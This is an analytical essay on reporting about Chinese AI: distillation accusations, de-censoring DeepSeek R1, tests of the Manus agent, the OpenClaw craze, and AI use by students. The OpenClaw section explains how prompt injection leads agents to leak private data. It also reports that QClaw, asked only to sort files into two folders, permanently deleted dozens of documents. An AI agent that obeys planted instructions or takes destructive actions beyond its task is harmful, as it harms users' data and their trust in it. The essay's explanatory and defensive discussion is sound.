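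It is still unclear how common this is. The committees picked three companies as illustrations. Their main finding on adoption is that Chinese models are already widely used, but much of that use is hard to track. The chairs also want Congress to act, and their 12 recommendations include building an American open-weight alternative and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

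The chairs compare the situation to that of Huawei, whose equipment spread through American phone networks before Congress set up a $5 billion program to remove it. The comparison is only partly right. An American company with its own copy of Qwen can keep running it whatever Alibaba or Beijing decides, but it can't count on getting the next version. It can also replace Qwen without removing physical equipment, though the chairs say this can take months.

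James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, raised a different worry in Scientific American, that users may not know whether a model sends their data to China. A model's weights are only numbers and can't open an internet connection, but the software around them can, and a model acting as an agent could in principle misuse that software. Running Qwen on American servers removes the most obvious route for data to reach China, but it doesn't show that the model is safe.

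### The dispute over distillation

Some American labs and politicians argue that Chinese models are cheap partly because they copy American ones. In *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of taking its model's outputs without permission to train competing models. Gwern's *'DeepSeek' directory* gives the scale as more than 16 million conversations through more than 24,000 fake accounts. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is itself normal, and DeepSeek published its own distilled versions of R1.

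The House committees go further and claim that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, which is harder to establish. The 16 million conversations, which three companies collected, would come to 32 billion tokens if they averaged 2,000 tokens each. That is about 0.1% of the 33 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained the larger V4 model. Even a share this small could matter, because labs use this kind of data late in training, when a few good examples of reasoning or programming can have a large effect. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the conversations, which only the labs could do.

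Distillation also can't explain everything Chinese labs have achieved. Much of DeepSeek's engineering went into compressing a model's memory of a long text and keeping thousands of slowly linked chips busy, and a lab can't learn how to do either from Claude's answers. Distillation could help explain why Chinese models do well on tasks that American models had already learned, but not why they are so cheap to run.

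In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would restrict foreign companies' use of American frontier models for distillation. White, in *Eight Days in China*, objects that distillation has mainly benefited open models that American businesses now use, so a ban would hurt American researchers and developers at least as much as Chinese labs. Those users do benefit, but the harm falls on Anthropic, and the objection does not rebut the charge about fake accounts. It would also be much weaker if American companies released comparable open models.

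### Censorship and the compressed R1

Chinese models have political restrictions because Chinese law requires them. In an April 2026 letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees traced the requirement to China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI. In a November 2025 article, *Quantum physicists have shrunk and "de-censored" DeepSeek R1*, Chen explained that companies build censorship into their models during training so that the output conforms to the law and to "socialist values". A company can also filter what appears in its app. People who download the weights avoid that filter, but the censorship built in during training remains.

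Chen's article was about an attempt by Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company, to remove political restrictions from DeepSeek R1 itself. The company used tensor networks, a mathematical method from quantum physics that replaces a large table of numbers with several smaller, linked ones that roughly reproduce it. Multiverse's *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025) describes removing more than 300 billion of R1's 671 billion weights, including some that the company had identified as storing political restrictions. Multiverse then retrained the model to recover its accuracy.

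To test for censorship, Multiverse asked the original and modified models roughly 25 questions on sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. It had OpenAI's GPT-5 rate how censored each answer was. According to Multiverse, the modified model gave factual answers comparable to those of Western models.

This is decent evidence that the modified model will discuss some famous taboos, but 25 questions are too few to show that the censorship is gone. A model that still censored one in ten sensitive questions would have about a 7% chance of answering 25 randomly chosen ones without censoring any. The questions also used well-known examples, while subtler bias may lie in what a model omits or how it describes a policy. Thomas Cao, who studies technology policy at Tufts University, raised a similar objection, telling Chen that censorship enters at every stage of training, beginning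 with the choice of data.

The test also doesn't show that Multiverse found the particular weights responsible, because the retraining could have changed the answers by itself. Perplexity, an American AI search company, had already loosened R1's restrictions with further training alone. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, Perplexity's experts listed about 300 subjects censored in China, and the company then identified 40,000 related prompts and trained the model on suitable answers. Perplexity published the resulting weights, so others can test them, while Multiverse offered its version through its own paid service and Amazon's marketplace.

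Multiverse also claimed that its model remained accurate on "all deep reasoning tasks", but most of the tests it named cover general knowledge, common sense or school mathematics. R1 was built for harder problems, and a model could lose some of its ability to solve them without doing much worse on these tests.

### What Chinese regulation covers

Chen appears not to have written an article about a particular Chinese AI law or about keeping powerful AI systems under human control. She covers regulation mainly where it affects a product or a company, as with R1's censorship. This suits an industry reporter, but it can give readers the impression that Chinese AI regulation is mostly about political speech.

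China now also regulates AI companions, chatbots that imitate a friend or partner, under rules that took effect in July 2026. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required providers to watch for emotional dependence and to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Many Western regulators share these concerns about users' health.

China's leaders also talk about risks from AI itself. In a 2026 speech, Xi called for China to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Sheehan warns in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* that "loss of control" in Chinese policy documents can mean either humans or the state losing control of AI. The two meanings could lead to different rules for open-weight models. Someone worried about dangerous abilities would want to test a model before release, whoever was going to use it,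 while someone worried about state control might care more about which models leave the country.

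## Manus, OpenClaw and everyday AI use in China

In the exchange with Thornhill, Chen suggested that China could gain more from AI by using it widely than by building the best models. Five of Chen's articles cover how people in China use AI, three on AI agents and the businesses around them and two on what students and other young people do with chatbots.

### Chen's test of Manus

Manus is an AI agent made by Butterfly Effect, a startup founded in China in 2022. When the company released it by invitation in March 2025, enthusiasts called it a second DeepSeek, though it ran on other companies' language models, including Anthropic's Claude. Manus gave these models a virtual computer with a web browser. Users could watch it work and take over when it got stuck.

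Chen gave it three assignments in *Everyone in AI is talking about Manus. We put it to the test* (March 2025):

| Assignment | Time | First result | After Chen's corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| List notable reporters who cover Chinese technology | Just over an hour | Five names and five "honorable mentions", with examples of work for only some | 30 names, with employers and notable work |
| Find two-bedroom apartments in New York | Under half an hour | No apartments without a private terrace or balcony, because Manus took "outdoor space" too literally | A broader list, sorted into groups such as "best value" |
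| Nominate 50 people for Innovators Under 35, the magazine's annual list | Three hours to the first result | Three full profiles | 50 names, with some fields and institutions heavily overrepresented |

Manus responded well to correction on the two smaller tasks. It also fixed some reporters' out-of-date employers when Chen asked it to check them. On the third task, Manus produced a solid list when asked for five candidates from China, though it favored people the Chinese media already liked. Chen gave up when the system warned that more text might make its performance worse. Paywalls and CAPTCHAs also hindered it.

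Chen concluded that Manus was like a capable intern. It gave better results on two of the three tasks than ChatGPT's Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing reports from web searches, but it was slower and failed more often.

Two wins out of three is very weak evidence that Manus was better. If the tools were equally good and each task had a winner, Manus would win at least two of the three tasks half the time. Chen was also the only judge and improved Manus's results with feedback, so the comparison is fair only if the other tool got the same help. The test is more useful for showing how Manus failed. Chen knew the field well enough to see that a list of five reporters was too short, but someone new to the field might have accepted it.

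Other early testers had mixed results. Fortune (2025) quotes Derya Unutmaz, a cancer immunologist, who praised its "great quality outcomes", and Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, who called it "a half-finished product". Some users complained of crashes and factual mistakes. A tester at United Nations University got a detailed report on Meta's Llama 4 model in about 15 minutes. But according to BGR's *Chinese AI Manus went viral like DeepSeek*, the news site TechCrunch couldn't get Manus to reserve a restaurant table, and when asked to build a game, Manus failed with an error after half an hour.

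Most of the successes were research tasks. A partly wrong research answer is still useful, but a restaurant booking either goes through or doesn't. All three of Chen's assignments were research, so they probably showed Manus at its best.

### What became of Manus

By June 2025, when Chen wrote *Manus has kick-started an AI agent boom in China*, startups such as Genspark and Flowith were offering similar agents. Many of them looked for customers abroad first, mainly because the best Western models weren't available in China. An agent's quality depends on the model it runs on, and a startup that built on Claude could serve an American more easily than someone in Beijing. In China it would have needed a Chinese model and faced competition from Tencent and ByteDance, which were preparing their own agents and already owned many of the apps an agent would have to use.

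Manus went further than most in leaving China. In April 2025 it raised $75 million in a round led by the American venture capital firm Benchmark. That summer it rebranded as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In December Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion and that no Chinese ownership would remain.

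Manus had moved to Singapore, but China still blocked its sale to Meta. Chan, Leung and Chan (2026), in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, report that China's main planning agency prohibited the purchase on April 27, 2026, in a one-line statement that gave no reasons. Manus's website already described the company as part of Meta. Unwinding the deal took months, and Manus told some users in August that it would delete data they had created since the purchase. On September 1 the company became independent again under its founders, as TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) also reports.

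In October Manus raised more than $500 million. *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) puts its valuation at twice what Meta had agreed to pay. 雷达财经's *Manus恢复“单身”身价再涨，但战场已“大变天”* (2026) cites reports that annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions, reached $400–500 million by the end of June 2026, up from just over $100 million in December. *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) describes the company's attempt to capture opportunities beyond China as a failure, which is true of the sale to Meta but not of the business.

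The valuation rose more slowly than revenue, so it fell from roughly 20 times recurring revenue in the Meta deal to 8–10 times in October. One likely reason is competition, since Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance all had agents on the market by then. Chen's explanation of why startups went abroad is sound on customers and models, but Manus's trouble came from ownership, a problem a startup can't solve by finding customers elsewhere.

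### OpenClaw and the business of installing it

OpenClaw, the agent behind China's biggest craze of early 2026, came from Austria. Caixin Global's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026) describes it as an open-source program by Peter Steinberger that runs on a user's own hardware and can manage documents, summarize email and do research. It sends the user's request to a language model, which chooses an action, such as opening a file. OpenClaw carries out the action, sends the result back to the model and repeats this until the task is finished. Users can add plugins called skills. People in China nicknamed OpenClaw "the lobster" and talked about "raising" one.

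OpenClaw is free but awkward to set up, so people without technical experience were willing to pay for help. In *Hustlers are cashing in on China's OpenClaw AI craze* (March 2026), Chen reported on Feng Qingyang, a software engineer whose installation service had completed 7,000 orders at about 248 yuan each. That comes to roughly 1.7 million yuan ($250,000) in sales, before labor costs.

Other companies offered help at public events. The Jamaica Gleaner's *The rapid embrace of AI in China* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes about 50 people waiting outside a Beijing internet company for engineers to install an agent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* reports that computer sales on Tmall, an Alibaba shopping site, rose 40% in March as people bought separate machines for their agents.

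All this is good evidence that many people wanted to try OpenClaw, but only weak evidence that they kept using it. An installer gets paid once, whether or not the customer finds a use for the agent.

National token figures may also be a poor measure of how many people use AI. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* (2026) reports that China's daily token use rose from 100 trillion at the end of 2025 to 140 trillion in March. But an agent can use far more tokens than a chatbot because it calls the model again at every step, so a fairly small number of people running agents all day could account for much of the increase.

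### Subsidies and security warnings

City governments offered OpenClaw ventures free computing credits and cash rewards. The Council on Foreign Relations describes them as competing to show support for priority technologies. Much the same incentive led officials to back data centers nobody needed. Afra Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, says in *OpenClaw AI mania in China* that local governments often can't tell promising projects from gimmicks. Wang had visited "AI towns" where the products were ordinary electronics with an AI label. Computing credits are less risky than a data center, though, because a city can stop offering them.

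National authorities were more worried. On March 10 China's cybersecurity emergency response team, CNCERT, warned about OpenClaw's risks. According to The Wire China, CNCERT identified four hazards, including misread instructions and malicious plugins that steal data. Snyk, an American security company, had found critical security problems in 13% of the skills on two popular sites.

Another danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. A language model receives both its user's orders and the page's contents as text, and can follow the hidden instructions as if they came from the user. A chatbot that does this may give a bad answer, but an agent with access to someone's files and accounts may send private data to the attacker.

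The authorities also told companies, in published guidelines, to keep humans in charge of high-risk actions, and barred employees of government agencies and state-owned companies from deploying OpenClaw. Meanwhile, some cities were paying people to build on the same software. There is some logic to having both policies, since a startup can experiment at its own risk while a leak from a ministry could harm the whole country. But the ban doesn't protect a retiree who installs OpenClaw at a public event and has no engineers to help, as a startup would.

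Some users soon wanted to remove OpenClaw. In mid-March, Cao and Jiang's *China's OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent* reported that "uninstall OpenClaw" was trending on Xianyu, Alibaba's secondhand marketplace. One seller charged 299 yuan to remove it, more than Feng charged to install it, but had completed only a little over 10 transactions, compared with Feng's 7,000 orders. Users can also delete the program themselves or stop running it, so paid removals can't show how many people stopped using it.

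According to Global Voices' *China catches 'lobster fever' as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026), the warnings led many users to switch to Chinese versions that seemed safer. A company that controls which skills are available can keep out some malicious ones, but an agent can still carry out instructions incorrectly. A consultant in Shanghai told The Wire China that QClaw, Tencent's tool for running OpenClaw through WeChat, permanently deleted dozens of documents after being told to sort files into two folders.

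### Fortune-telling and coursework

Chen's article *How DeepSeek became a fortune teller for China's youth* (March 2025) describes young people asking DeepSeek for readings based on bazi, a traditional system that derives a person's character and fortunes from the year, month, day and hour of birth. Sixth Tone's *Can AI Change the Fate of China's Fortune-Tellers?* quotes a typical prompt, in which the user tells the model to act as a bazi master and asks when their luck will change.

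DeepSeek's R1 suits fortune-telling well because users can see its reasoning. A prediction that appears to work through a birth chart can look more careful than one given without explanation, but it is no more likely to come true.

Lu reports in *Why Chinese youth embrace AI fortune-telling despite critics labelling it scam* that a hashtag for DeepSeek fortune-telling had passed 55 million views on a Chinese social media platform. Users mostly asked about careers and love, and liked that AI was cheaper and faster than a human fortune-teller. The number of users is probably far lower than 55 million, since one person can view many posts and never ask for a reading. Some people may do it for fun and others because they are anxious about finding work, so the practice isn't clear evidence of faith in AI.

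In *Chinese universities want students to use more AI, not less* (July 2025), Chen described a change in how universities treat students' use of AI. Lorraine He, a 24-year-old law student, said that two years earlier teachers had told her to avoid AI in assignments, and students bought access to ChatGPT through unofficial copies of the site. Her professors had since begun to encourage AI use within limits. Liu Bingyu, a law professor, told Chen that students could use AI as a brainstorming partner or devil's advocate, but that the quality of the output depended on what they put in. The magazine reviewed the AI strategies of 46 leading universities and found that nearly all had added AI courses or degrees in the past year.

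Chen cited a survey by MyCOS, a Chinese education research company, in which only 1% of students and faculty said they never used AI for study or work, and nearly 60% said they used it at least several times a week. CGTN's *Chinese universities introduce regulations on AI use in academic writing* (2025) reports that the survey covered more than 3,000 people. It also reports that nearly 30% of students used AI mainly to write papers or assignments, a less encouraging finding that helps explain why universities were setting limits.

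China Services Info's *Universities seek to restrict AI use by students* reports that Tianjin University of Science and Technology requires students to revise an undergraduate thesis if a detector attributes 40% or more of it to AI. Journalism and communication schools at two other universities cap AI-generated text at 20% of an assignment and require students to mark that text in red.

Such limits depend on detectors, which students can try to beat. Asia News Network's *Artificial intelligence usage on student theses debated in Chinese universities* reports a growing market for services that lower a thesis's "AI rate", some of which use AI for the rewriting. A student who pays for this may use more AI as a result, and a low score is then weak evidence of who wrote the thesis.

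Chen's headline is therefore too broad. Many Chinese universities want students to learn to use AI but not to have it write their theses. A Western university could easily hold both views too. The leading universities in the magazine's review may also have more money and staff for AI courses than most.

### Are people in China keener on AI?

Chen's cases alone don't show how widespread interest in AI agents is in China. People who queue for an agent are bound to be keener than average, and China is populous enough to have many such queues even if most people there aren't interested.

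Surveys are better evidence, and they show a large gap. Chen's university article cited a finding that 80% of people in China were excited about AI products, compared with 35% in the US and 38% in Britain. The gap has since widened, according to Ipsos (2026), which surveyed 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries in March and April:

| Share who agree that AI products and services... | China | US | Britain | 32-country average |
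|---|---|---|---|---|
| make them excited | 83% | 33% | 29% | 51% |
| make them nervous | 40% | 64% | 62% | 50% |
| have more benefits than drawbacks | 85% | 38% | 38% | 55% |

Online surveys in China probably inflate the Chinese figures because they reach too many young, urban and educated people, but this is unlikely to explain the gap with the US. Even if the survey missed 40% of Chinese adults and only 33% of those adults were excited, the same share as in the US, the national figure would still be 63%.

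Chinese respondents may also be more inclined to agree with survey statements in general. They agreed more than average that they understand AI, that companies will protect their data and even that people can be trusted not to discriminate. But they agreed less than average that AI makes them nervous, so this tendency can't explain all of the difference.

But large shares of people were also excited about AI in India (79%), Thailand (77%) and Indonesia (76%). Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* groups the US with Canada, Australia and Britain as unusually nervous countries. Comparing China only with the US therefore makes China look more exceptional than it is. The share of Chinese respondents who were nervous about AI also rose from 34% in 2024 to 40% in 2026, while the share who were excited rose only from 80% to 83%.

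Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* argues that Chinese enthusiasm for AI is partly fear. After the mass layoffs at state companies in the 1990s, many people concluded that nobody would help those who failed to adapt, and they have since rushed to learn English, then programming and now AI. Someone with this attitude could truthfully tell a pollster that AI has more benefits than drawbacks and still feel they had no choice but to use it.

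The OpenClaw queues fit this account. Sun Lei, a 41-year-old human resources manager at the Beijing event, told the Associated Press, "I'm worried about falling behind in technological developments." Sun also had a practical motive, hoping the tool would help screen job candidates. Chen's later reporting also shows that not everyone is eager to use AI. An April 2026 article, *Chinese tech workers are starting to train their AI doubles—and pushing back*, covers workers who resist.

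Chen's argument about the spread of AI in China depends on people there using it more than people elsewhere, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that they are more enthusiastic about it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites an online survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG in which over 80% of employees in China said they used AI regularly at work, compared with about half in most North American and European countries. The difference between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education. But Stanford HAI notes that in data on whole populations, adoption tends to be higher in richer countries.
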